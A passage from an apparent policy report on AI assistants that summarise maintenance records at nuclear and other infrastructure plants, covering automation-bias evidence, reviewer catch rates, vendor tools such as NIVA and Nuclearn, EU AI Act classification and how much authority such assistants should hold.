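She could write down what she would need to find before agreeing to extend the deferral. For pump 2B, that might be recent vibration readings, an engineering evaluation that covers the new period, and an explanation of why there is still no spare bearing. This would take two or three minutes. When the summary arrived without any readings after June, she could compare it with her list. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it targets omissions, which the other remedies mostly miss.

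### Training and experience

The 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but they still lost 14 points. The training was not enough to prevent the loss, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training reduced it.

Warnings may be the wrong kind of training. Stein reports that pilots learn more from experiencing deliberate failures of the automation than from being told that failures happen, although even this doesn't remove the bias. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a related finding, that experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied. A maintenance engineer who has been caught out by a planted omission will probably read the next summary more carefully, but it is unclear how long the effect would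 last.

Long experience of the work itself helps more, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
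| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those cases wrong. A plant that gives the assistant to new engineers because they know the least history would be giving it to the people least able to catch its errors.

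This experiment, like most of the others, used far more errors than a good assistant would make. It is hard to know which way that distorts the results, but frequent errors should make people suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share when errors are rare. Stein argues that the worst failures of an aid that is right 95% of the time may come after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort. If he is right, a better model would make fewer errors, but its users would miss a larger share of them.

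### A second reviewer

Suppose an operator produces 5,000 summaries a year, 1% of them contain a consequential error, and the engineers who review them catch 70% of those errors:

errors that pass = summaries × error rate × share missed = 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 15

Both rates are assumptions, as nobody has measured either for maintenance summaries. The 70% catch rate may be optimistic. Biro's simulation implies a rate of 25% to 35%, at which 33 to 38 of the 50 errors would be missed.

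An obvious response is to add a second reviewer. If both people read the same summary, the 15 errors the first reviewer missed are very likely to be harder to find than the ones he caught. So even if the second reviewer also catches 70% of errors overall, she will probably catch fewer than 70% of these 15, which would leave more than four or five.

Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors are visible in the summary itself, such as an approval dated after the work it approved. The other ten are omissions that show up only in the underlying records. A reviewer who reads only the summary might catch 85% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones, or 70% overall.

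| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the summaries | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First reviewer catches | 34 | 1 | 35 |
| Left after the first review | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Second reviewer catches | 5.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Left after both reviews | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The second reviewer is exactly as good as the first, but she catches 40% of the remaining errors instead of 70% because the first has already removed most of the easy ones. About eight of the nine errors that both reviewers miss are omissions.

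The medical summaries suggest that omissions are common, so we can try the calculation with 20 visible errors and 30 hidden ones. The first reviewer catches only 20 of the 50, and the second catches about five of the remaining 30.

Even these figures assume that the second reviewer tries as hard as the first. She may check less carefully if she knows that a colleague has already approved the summary, and so may he if he knows that she will review it after him. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that people who read a machine's output tend to adopt its assumptions, so their mistakes start to resemble the machine's. Two engineers who have both read that pump 2B has an approved deferral may both fail to ask whether anyone measured its vibration.

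A reviewer who searched the records without seeing the summary would be much more useful. If she caught 70% of the remaining errors of both kinds, only four or five of the original 15 would go undetected. But she would be doing the work the assistant was meant to save, so a plant could probably use such a reviewer only for its most serious decisions.

Making one person clearly responsible may also help. In experiments that Stein describes, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following a procedure did not have the same effect. This is a concern for any plant that relies on extra signatures, since each one can make the others seem less important.

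### What engineers miss without an assistant

Engineers overlook records even without AI. At North Hyde, a category 1 moisture reading sat in National Grid's system for more than six years. When De Silva and colleagues tested practitioners on engineers' rules, they got only 38% of the questions about pumps right. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the clinicians were about as inaccurate as the AI.

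Whether 15 missed errors a year is an improvement depends on how many engineers would miss without the assistant. If engineers searching the files by hand overlooked something consequential in 2% of 5,000 cases, they would miss 100, and the assistant would be a large improvement. At a rate of 0.2% they would miss ten, and the assistant would make things slightly worse. Nobody has published this comparison for maintenance.

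In medicine, doctors with an AI assistant have mostly, but not always, done better than doctors without one. *AI Consilium* describes one trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. In another, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

People also make different errors when they use an aid, which the totals don't show. In the early experiment with the automated aid, people working without the aid made more mistakes overall but noticed nearly all of the six events that its users often missed. An engineer who reads the pump's file by hand may well overlook a line in a shift log, but she would almost certainly notice that the vibration readings stop. With a summary, she might learn what the log says but miss that the readings stop, and a plant can't assume that the two mistakes are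 equally harmful.

### Loss of skill

The comparison with unaided engineers could also change over time. Engineers who search old records learn which technician writes clear notes and where the contractor's readings end up, and they use that knowledge to notice when a summary is incomplete. If the assistant does the searching for several years, new engineers may never gain that knowledge, and the plant would rely on reviewers who know the records only through summaries.

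The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Laboratory experiments on process control have found that people who used a highly automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual work. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work with language models, in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Stein expects staff who stop doing routine reviews to lose the fluency they need to judge the AI's failures, but he is reasoning from other industries, and no one has followed maintenance engineers for long enough to find out whether he is right.

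Even without AI, some of the knowledge is already disappearing as experienced staff retire. For a new engineer with nobody to ask, a summary with links may be a better introduction to a pump's history than several thousand unsorted tickets. She is more likely to learn from it if she opens the records, and the periodic manual reviews Stein proposes would give her a reason to. For pump 2B, she would work through the six records herself, perhaps once a year, before reading the assistant's summary.

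## What is known from assistants already in use

American nuclear plants have begun using AI to read their records before experiments have shown whether maintenance engineers catch its mistakes. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to use AI in their operations in 2026 and that most took it. That is fast for a cautious industry. But "AI" here could mean anything from a document search to software that sorts fault reports. Most published claims about how well these tools work come from companies that sell them or have invested in them.

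### The industry's shared assistant

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) has the broadest backing. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, developed it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for plants and reviews their performance; EPRI, a research institute; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association. After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced on 18 August that North American nuclear plants belonging to these bodies could use it.

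NIVA has had more oversight from its customers than most software gets. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, presented to a symposium at the US regulator, Austin (2026) says that INPO sponsors the project, EPRI manages it, and five power companies sit on the oversight committee with the three bodies. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, says in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* that the bodies chose his company through a competition. But the bodies also helped build NIVA, so their praise for it in the announcement is not independent evidence.

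NIVA uses retrieval and cites the source records in its answers. Its Knowledge Assistant answers questions from documents such as NRC guides, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports. Its Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of problems at other plants, matching on meaning as well as keywords. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, Atomic Canyon trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, which it says taught them nuclear terms and acronyms. This training should help with formal documents, but it probably helps less with a technician's note such as "DE brg noisy", because a regulator's files contain little such shorthand.

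An engineer worried about pump 2B could use NIVA to learn how similar bearings failed elsewhere. But NIVA draws mainly on documents the industry shares, so it probably couldn't tell her why her own plant extended the deferral. Atomic Canyon's other product, Neutron, is much closer to a maintenance history assistant because it connects to one station's procedures, engineering records and maintenance history. The company announced Neutron's installation at Diablo Canyon in November 2024. Atomic Canyon hopes to sign more contracts with individual plants, Axios reports, so releasing NIVA also helps it sell Neutron.

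The August announcement gives no error rates for the pilot. It reports that users have "started to see benefits" and quotes five executives, none of them an engineer. The one from Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator and an early user, says only that his company is "exploring" how AI tools can help its employees. Sources differ even on Constellation's reactor count, which is easy to check. The announcement gives 26, and World Nuclear News gives 21.

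A third function, for troubleshooting, is still in development. Atomic Canyon describes it as guiding users through technical questions with vetted information. EPRI, in its slides, describes it as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions", which sounds more ambitious. A plan for pump 2B might propose greasing the bearing, checking the shaft's alignment and running the pump until the next outage. The engineer would then review a proposed decision already affected by any error in the history.

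In March, Austin scheduled the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026. By August, Atomic Canyon aimed to begin a pilot later in the year. The delay could have many causes, but planning a repair may well have turned out to be harder than finding a document.

### From old records to live alarms

Nuclearn, run by Bradley Fox, sells several tools that work on a plant's own records. Its assistant, AtomAssist, summarises long documents, answers questions about them, and writes evaluations and work plans, according to *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* by SJF Ventures, an investor in the company.

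Nuclearn clearly has many customers, although the published figures count different things. SJF, an investor, says Nuclearn reaches roughly half of the US reactor fleet. Another investor, Nucleation Capital (2026), says it reaches more than 65 reactors worldwide. The two figures are compatible, since half of the US fleet is about 47 reactors and Nuclearn also has customers in Canada and Britain. IT之家 reports more than 65 US "partners", which may not mean reactors.

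Nuclearn claims that its language model, Gamma2, used 20 years of data to resolve a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant in under four hours (Seed Daily, 2025). These pumps supply water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply fails. If the account is accurate, this is an impressive use of old maintenance records. But one success that a vendor chose to publicise doesn't show how often the model proposes the wrong cause. An engineer would also want to know whether the pump stayed fixed and what the plant's staff already suspected.

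Nuclearn launched Equipment AI on 30 July 2026. The product combines work history, operator logs and condition reports with sensor data and alarms. Nuclearn (2026) says it is live at several plants and has significantly sped up diagnosis and responses to alarms, but gives no figures.

When software reads sensor data, the engineer has to use the history more quickly, though the software gains no power over the equipment. She can take a day to decide on a deferral, but when pump 2B sets off a vibration alarm, she wants to know within minutes whether the alarm is real. If the software wrongly assigned the log entry about greasing to 2B, she might dismiss a real alarm before anyone had checked.

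There is still a good argument for the product. Nuclearn points out that the facts needed to judge an alarm are usually spread across several disconnected systems, and engineers with little time are the least able to search them all. An assistant limited to maintenance history would also have had a problem on Piper Alpha, where the important fact was only a few hours old. Current data would avoid that problem, but the fact was in a suspended permit, and the launch announcement doesn't list permits among the product's sources.

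In August, Nuclearn (2026) announced a partnership with GSE Solutions, which makes plant simulators, and listed "AI-assisted operator decision support" among the features it intends to build. This would bring Nuclearn's software closer to the control room, though advising operators is a long way from controlling a reactor. A researcher named Zhao says in Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) that the industry is not going to let AI "take control". Lauderdale also expects people to be involved in running plants for a very long time. Neither statement rules out software that influences what operators decide.

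### Sorting condition reports

CAP AI, which SJF says half of the US fleet uses, sorts new condition reports in a plant's corrective action programme (CAP), the process for recording problems and fixing them. Plants want this, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, because staff report everything from broken office chairs to broken piping, and experienced people then spend tens of hours judging how serious each problem is and what to do about it. The article puts the cost to the industry at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Idaho National Laboratory has built its own tool, MIRACLE, to automate the handling of these reports.

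SJF writes that, "in one case", CAP AI and a related Nuclearn tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports. The related tool helps plants comply with the Maintenance Rule, a US regulation that requires them to monitor whether their maintenance is effective. SJF says this saved more than 5,600 hours of engineers' time with "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support". It does not name the plant, state the period the figures cover or define accuracy.

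The reported time saving is plausible, at about ten minutes for each automated report. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* puts screening by hand at 15 minutes a report. But its estimate of customers' savings is based on the software automating only about 50% of reports. At 40 reports a day and 15 minutes each, automating 50% would save about 1,800 hours a year, and 87% about 3,200. A plant should probably budget for the lower rate, since the company itself uses it.

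The 99.95% accuracy figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. If it covers every automated report, the software got about 17 of 33,000 wrong. Suppose 1% of those reports, or 330, needed urgent attention. The software would have missed about 5% of them if all 17 mistakes were urgent problems marked as minor, but none if they were all minor problems marked as urgent.

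When software sorts reports, its labels can affect who sees a report, how soon they see it, and perhaps whether anyone asks if the equipment can still do its job, even though the software approves nothing. For example, CR-1187 was the report that first described the noisy bearing in pump 2B. If the software labels it a routine repair, it goes to a maintenance planner and waits its turn, but if the label is a possible threat to a cooling pump, the shift operators and an engineer may look at it the same day. Plants don't always document such early judgements, so a wrong label could be difficult to trace later.

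The consultancy ScottMadden would take automation further, and asks whether a plant's screening committee, which normally reviews incoming condition reports, still needs to see every one. Sending the committee fewer reports would save considerable time, but it would never see a serious report that the software had marked as minor, so it could not correct the mistake. Staff would notice the opposite mistake, such as a broken chair marked as urgent, within hours. A plant that judged the software by the mistakes its staff noticed would therefore overestimate how well the software finds serious problems.

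People also make mistakes in this work, as Reuters Events points out. Reading reports about office chairs is a poor use of an experienced engineer's time, and with fewer trivial reports to read, the committee could spend longer on the pump. Software that reliably sent serious results to someone with authority might also have helped at North Hyde.

The label also becomes part of the equipment's history. If the record does not show that software assigned it, a history assistant might three years later find CR-1187 marked "low significance" and report that the plant had judged the fault minor, even though no person had assessed it.

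### Whether engineers need to write the documents themselves

The most developed criticism of AI in nuclear paperwork concerns licensing, in which an operator shows the regulator that it adequately controls a plant's risks. In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to tools that draft licensing documents. Their criticism covers Atomic Canyon, which had announced a licensing project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory a few months earlier (Axios, *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025).

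Guerra and Khlaaf begin with the purpose of the documents. In Britain, for example, an operator must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. To make that argument, engineers have to identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and serious it would be, and compare ways of preventing it. The document records their reasoning. The principle is that the people responsible for a risk should understand and control it. A tool that produces the document faster defeats the document's purpose if the engineers end up understanding less.

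They also argue that very small mistakes in licensing can have catastrophic consequences, and that generative AI would probably introduce such mistakes. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear licensing. Both authors support nuclear power. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says that nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

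The argument about understanding applies to maintenance documents that contain a judgement. The engineer who wrote EV-212, the evaluation for pump 2B, had to work out why the pump could run until October and why 7.1 mm/s was the right limit. If AtomAssist had drafted it and she had only corrected the wording, perhaps nobody at the plant could defend the limit. An assistant that finds and quotes EV-212 two years later doesn't replace that reasoning, but it does replace some of the reading through which engineers get to know the plant's records. The argument therefore applies partly to history assistants, but it is much stronger against software that drafts new evaluations.

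The argument about small mistakes is weaker. As Guerra and Khlaaf themselves describe, nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, several layers of protection that keep one failure from causing an accident. This makes a catastrophe from one small drafting error unlikely. People also make errors in licensing documents, so AI drafts should be compared with theirs. AI Now's evidence that language models are unreliable includes a 2024 paper on short factual questions. That paper is old for this field, and answering such questions is quite different from drafting a document from retrieved records.

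The industry usually replies that a person remains in charge. Microsoft's Nelli Babayan described her company's licensing drafts as "created for human refinement" in Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025), published four months before the AI Now report. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets "maybe" 70% to 90% of the way, and that the expert then has to examine the result and is ultimately responsible for it.

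Human review protects against mistakes only if the reviewers find them, and the physicians in Biro's simulation mostly didn't. The argument about understanding also still applies with review, because an engineer can correct a draft without working through its reasoning. Her responsibility for the drafts she signs doesn't help much either, because she is responsible whether or not she could have written them.

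Harter gives a better answer, that spending less time on drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. If that happens, engineers might understand the plant better. But an operator could also use the saved hours to employ fewer engineers. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn's founders complain that many sites now have 700 to 800 or more staff per reactor, and blame the "bloat" on documentation, compliance and administration. On their website, they promise more output "without increasing headcount". Lauderdale says AI should help workers do more and never replace them, and that the industry can't expand as planned without it. He may be right about the need, because engineers are scarce, but that scarcity also leaves fewer people to check the drafts.

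### The regulator's own use of AI

The NRC uses AI for some of its own office work. Its tools include Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, and SimplifAI, which it built itself, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The agency is rewriting its AI strategy for 2027 and beyond. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, wants to judge success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find relevant information faster, without any loss of quality or independence in the agency's decisions. She also hopes new employees will be able to draw on decades of institutional knowledge, and plants want something very similar from a history assistant.

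Carusone wants staff to know when AI is appropriate, how to check and challenge its output, and when human judgement must prevail. When companies the NRC regulates use AI, she says, the agency needs to understand what a tool does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. The NRC is still working out whether its regulatory approach needs to change, and its own use of Copilot doesn't imply approval of any product a plant buys.

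Regulators have also started to look at AI in real-time monitoring, which is relevant to Equipment AI. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international project whose participants developed and worked through a use case for this kind of monitoring at nuclear plants. Such an exercise can show which questions a regulator should ask, but not how a product performs at a plant.

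### Time saved and results nobody has published

Experience with assistants already in use is most convincing as evidence of demand. Idaho National Laboratory held detailed discussions with a large North American nuclear utility, and the laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) has the automation of work management as one of its three main subjects. Plants have since bought tools to search regulations, look up failures elsewhere, sort reports and diagnose faults. How often their engineers use these tools is less clear, because a count of reactors with access includes plants where hardly anyone logs in.

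The companies also publish estimates of time saved. Jensen Hughes, an engineering firm, advertises a competitor to CAP AI in *Data Advisr™ AI-Driven Maintenance + CR Processing for Nuclear Facilities*. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes how NuScale, which designs small reactors, uses Nuclearn's assistant.

| Source | Interest | Claim | What a buyer would still need to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
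| SJF Ventures | Investor in Nuclearn | 5,600 hours saved on 38,000 condition reports | Which plant, over what period, and how many serious reports the software missed |
| Jensen Hughes | Vendor | Review of condition reports takes up to 80% less time | The typical saving |
| Nuclear Engineering International, on NuScale | Trade press reporting a company announcement | Searches take up to 80% less time | The typical saving, and the time spent checking |
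| Nuclearn, on Equipment AI | Vendor | Faster diagnosis and response to alarms | Any figure |

"Up to 80%" is the best case, and time spent checking would reduce the saving, as with IBM's estimate for Condition Insight. If an assistant cuts a two-hour search to 24 minutes and the engineer then spends 40 minutes opening the cited records, she saves 47% of the two hours. That is still very useful, but if the plant planned its staffing around 80%, she would have no time to check the records.

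None of these figures measures how often an assistant leaves out something important, and users can't report a missing record if they don't know it exists. Dan Yurman, who writes about the nuclear industry, notes that in compliance work it is critical to know whether a search of the NRC's document system has found all the right documents. NIVA's citations can't show whether a search has done so.

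The published claims also don't show whether engineers make better decisions. A faster diagnosis is an improvement only if it is right at least as often as before, and the effects of a bad deferral can take a long time to appear. If an engineer extended a deferral in September 2026 because a summary was incomplete, the equipment might run without trouble until well into 2027. NIVA's fleetwide release is too recent for many such cases to have been discovered.

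It will take even longer to find out whether assistants prevent accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that missing maintenance history contributes to one serious equipment failure in every 50 years of a reactor's operation. The 94 US reactors would then have about two such failures a year, and an assistant that prevented half of them would reduce that to about one. But even without the assistant, 44% of years would have one or none by chance, so a single good year would be weak evidence that it worked. The accidents that worry people most are far rarer, so an effect on them would take longer still to detect.

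Results from nuclear plants may also be a poor guide for other industries. Nuclear operators have detailed records, staff who review condition reports, and industry bodies that share reports of failures. A small water company may have few of these. An assistant could save its engineers a lot of searching, but it would have less information to find, and the company might have nobody on site with time to notice what was missing.

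## Where the assistant's authority should stop

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber-security centre and seven other government agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". OT is operational technology, and "safety" here means protecting people and property from physical harm. The agencies' main worry is that a model can make up a plausible but false answer.

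They don't define "safety decision". Stopping a pump that cools something dangerous is clearly one. Extending the deferral for pump 2B is less obvious, because a manager does it in business software with days to think. But the pump could fail as a result, so it makes sense to count the extension as a safety decision if the pump has a safety function.

A history assistant doesn't make such decisions, but the agencies warn that false information can lead decision makers into unsafe operating conditions, and that operators who rely too much on AI may miss whatever the AI misses.

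The agencies prefer data to flow one way, with the control network sending out what the AI system needs and the AI system getting no standing connection back in. For pump 2B, the plant could copy the vibration readings to the business network every night for the assistant to read. An attacker who took over the assistant would then have no route through it to the pump, but the assistant's data would always be somewhat old.

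The agencies suggest putting an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change management, the formal procedure for assessing, approving, carrying out and recording a proposed change. A recommendation to keep pump 2B running would then need the same evaluation and signature as a colleague's suggestion. The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

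The guidance is voluntary, and its "almost certainly" expresses expert judgement, not backed by an error rate or experiment. One of its examples describes an imaginary company that wants AI to predict generator failures, and the only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the AI could miss a failing part and the company would replace it too late, which is usually worse.

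### When EU law treats the tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules probably won't apply to most history assistants. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, which must be accurate and allow human oversight. In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

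The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how the Commission reads those words. A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly against physical harm. Software that only informs, supports or organises doesn't qualify. The system must also be used by an organisation that a member state has formally identified as a critical entity. As a result, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the same system can be high-risk at one organisation and not at another.

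On this reading, an assistant that finds and quotes records for pump 2B isn't a safety component. One that points out missing readings is harder to classify, because the Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting a need for maintenance that could directly lead to physical harm if left undone. Reporting that a noisy bearing has gone eight months without a reading comes close to that.

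Most of the Commission's examples suggest that the assistant is not high-risk. The Commission places predictive-maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because other safety measures keep working without them. It also wants companies to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. The classification may therefore depend on what else protects the pump. The assistant is an extra if the plant has a vibration alarm and its own check for overdue readings, but a regulator could more easily call it a safety component if the plant bought it to replace that check.

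The draft is less clear about tools that support decisions. It counts systems as high-risk if they detect anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown, but exempts systems that detect anomalies for a human operator to check. In a related example about software that warns of likely power cuts, the Commission reasons that a false warning doesn't cause a power cut. That is true, but the example, like the generator example in the joint guidance, leaves out missed warnings, which are the more worrying error for a history assistant.

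A supplier whose system falls within a listed use can still claim an exemption if the system only performs a "preparatory task" for someone else's assessment. The Act gives indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples. The European Commission would allow general supporting information but not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. By that standard, "the evaluation expired on 31 October 2024" is probably preparatory, but "pump 2B can run until October 2025" is not. Even the first statement might not qualify, because the Commission's example is software that supplies relevant legal provisions without analysing the individual case.

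McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little in infrastructure, since a system that directly protects equipment does more than preparatory work. A maintenance-history assistant is more likely to fall outside the high-risk class by not being a safety component than by qualifying for the exemption.

Requiring human approval doesn't change the assistant's risk class, because the Commission classifies a system by the supplier's intended purpose and treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. It would also assess connected programs together. If the assistant's summaries fed one program that ranked pumps and another that scheduled the work, the supplier couldn't have the summaries assessed separately. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that restrictions in the terms of use won't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the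 supplier's marketing promotes high-risk uses. A supplier therefore can't rely on a contract that describes the assistant as a document search tool if it advertises the assistant as a way to protect equipment.

Nuclear plants have been early buyers of such assistants but are largely outside this part of the Act. The draft excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, though it might include some in a plant's electrical equipment. Railways aren't on the infrastructure list either, but AI embedded in rail systems can be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

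### Dates and unfinished guidance

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to Legal 500, they will apply to critical infrastructure and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

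The rule on design changes could affect assistants that keep gaining functions. For example, a water company might install one in 2026 to search its records. If the vendor adds a function in 2028 that makes it a safety component, the company could end up using a high-risk system it hadn't intended to buy.

The Commission's guidelines were also not final as of 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500, though the vendor Secure Privacy writes that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even that version won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

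The draft also predates the July law, which changed the definition of a safety component. When EU negotiators agreed the change, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* said it narrowed the definition, so that functions that only assist users or optimise performance wouldn't automatically count if their failure created no safety risk. The new wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still covers components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

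The part about failure can cover a system that its supplier doesn't describe as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the draft's rules for products. Software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient counts as a safety component, because its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. An incomplete summary is less directly connected to harm, since an engineer and usually an alarm could still catch the problem, but it would be useful if the final guidelines confirmed this.

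Suppliers don't yet have most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the EU had published one, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development.

### Who has to sign

Under US nuclear guidance, the licensed senior operator on shift would still have to approve an operability determination drafted by a language model. In Britain, nuclear inspectors expect a longer maintenance interval to be authorised and justified, and a model's recommendation alone wouldn't meet either requirement. A history assistant could still help an engineer find the evidence.

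If an engineer approves a deferral because a summary was incomplete, whether she is personally at fault would depend on national law, and probably on what she could reasonably have checked. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but "humans" could mean the engineer, her manager or the company's directors.

A plant could require an engineer to sign off on maintenance decisions, and hold her to blame for them, without giving her enough time to read the records. If she then only accepted what the assistant proposed, authority over those decisions would have moved to the assistant, even though her signature still recorded her as responsible.

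### Seven outputs for one pump

Suppose pump 2A is on standby while pump 2B runs. On 10 March 2025, an assistant with enough access could produce any of the following.

| Output | For pump 2B | What authority has moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoting a lapsed condition | "EV-212 required monthly readings and covered the pump until the end of October 2024" | Almost none, though the assistant chooses which records the engineer sees |
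| Noting a gap | "No readings found after June 2024" | Very little, because an engineer set the requirement and software only counts |
| Ranking urgency | "2B is 14th of 30 pumps" | The engineer's choice of what to examine |
| Recommending continued running | "2B can run until October 2025" | The engineering judgement, though not the signature |
| Drafting a work order | An unissued order to replace the bearing | The first version of the job's scope, priority and date |
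| Changing the schedule | The replacement moves from October to December | The manager's and planner's power to decide when the work happens |
| Starting the standby pump | 2A starts and 2B stops | The shift crew's control of the equipment |

The biggest early change comes when the assistant goes from noting a gap to ranking the pumps. An engineer can check the first two outputs against the records by looking for the condition in EV-212 and for a July reading in the database. But no record can confirm that 2B should be 14th, because that depends on how somebody weighs missing readings on one pump against, say, a leaking seal on another. If she only has time to examine ten pumps before the outage, the ranking in effect determines that she won't look at 2B.

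When the assistant recommends keeping the pump running, it takes over the work that EV-212's author did when she argued that 7.1 mm/s was a safe limit. The recommendation may also depend on facts that aren't in the maintenance history, such as how badly the plant will need cooling in August. The engineer has made the decision if she works through the argument and agrees, but if she agrees because it sounds sensible, the assistant has more or less made it for her.

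Drafting a work order can involve less judgement than making the recommendation above it in the table. A draft that copies the wording of order 40312 and leaves the priority and date blank is mostly clerical. The main risk is that someone later widens the assistant's permission from saving drafts to issuing orders. The record should show that software wrote the draft. CISA and its partners similarly recommend that logs identify an AI system separately from people and other machines.

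Changing the schedule is the first output that takes effect without anyone's agreement, though it also sounds clerical. Moving the replacement to December would extend the deferral past its expiry date without an evaluation or a signature. Moving it earlier could also be unsafe, because technicians might end up dismantling 2B while 2A is out of service.

Starting the standby pump is a live operational change. The assistant would need a connection into the control network to do it, which the one-way flow of data is meant to prevent. The assistant's records might also be a day old, and pump 2A might be missing a part, as pump A was on Piper Alpha.

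### The case for history only

The best argument for stopping after the first two outputs is that an engineer can check them. She can open EV-212 and see whether the assistant quoted it correctly. A plant can also enforce much of this limit through permissions and fixed display formats. The limit then depends less on people noticing bad advice, which the physicians in the experiments often failed to do.

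Often the assistant only needs to supply facts. The engineers who set the conditions for the North Hyde deferral may have lacked one old test result. National Grid already had written guidance on what to do about such a result, so the engineers wouldn't have needed a model to recommend anything.

Limiting the assistant to summarising history also reduces how much new technology a plant has to justify. In its summary of the joint guidance, the NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency and one of the partners, encourages operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Under the full guidance, operators should first consider whether an established tool would do. A simple automatic list would probably be enough for overdue readings.

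The disadvantage is that a history assistant can say frustratingly little. It could report that the evaluation has lapsed and that vibration was rising when the readings stopped, without adding that somebody should measure the pump today. An experienced engineer will immediately see the need for a measurement, but a new one might not.

### The case for advice that an engineer approves

Engineers at plants already prepare proposals, which somebody with authority accepts or rejects. An AI recommendation could go through the same process, and CISA and its partners allow for this.

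Supporters can also argue that advice is safer when the assistant states it openly. A summary that selects reassuring facts encourages the engineer to wait but gives her no stated conclusion to dispute. If the assistant instead writes "keep running until October, because vibration was below the limit in June", she can object that June was nine months ago. The plant can also keep the recommendation and later compare it with what happened to the bearing.

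Good advice helps on average, as accurate AI did in the study of American clinicians that Stein describes. A plant with too few engineers might gain more than those clinicians did, because otherwise some of its pumps might go unexamined.

This position depends on the engineer being able to recognise bad advice. In the same study, biased AI did more harm than accurate AI did good, so if engineers approve advice without checking it, the plant could end up worse off than with no advice.

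### The case for gradual automatic control

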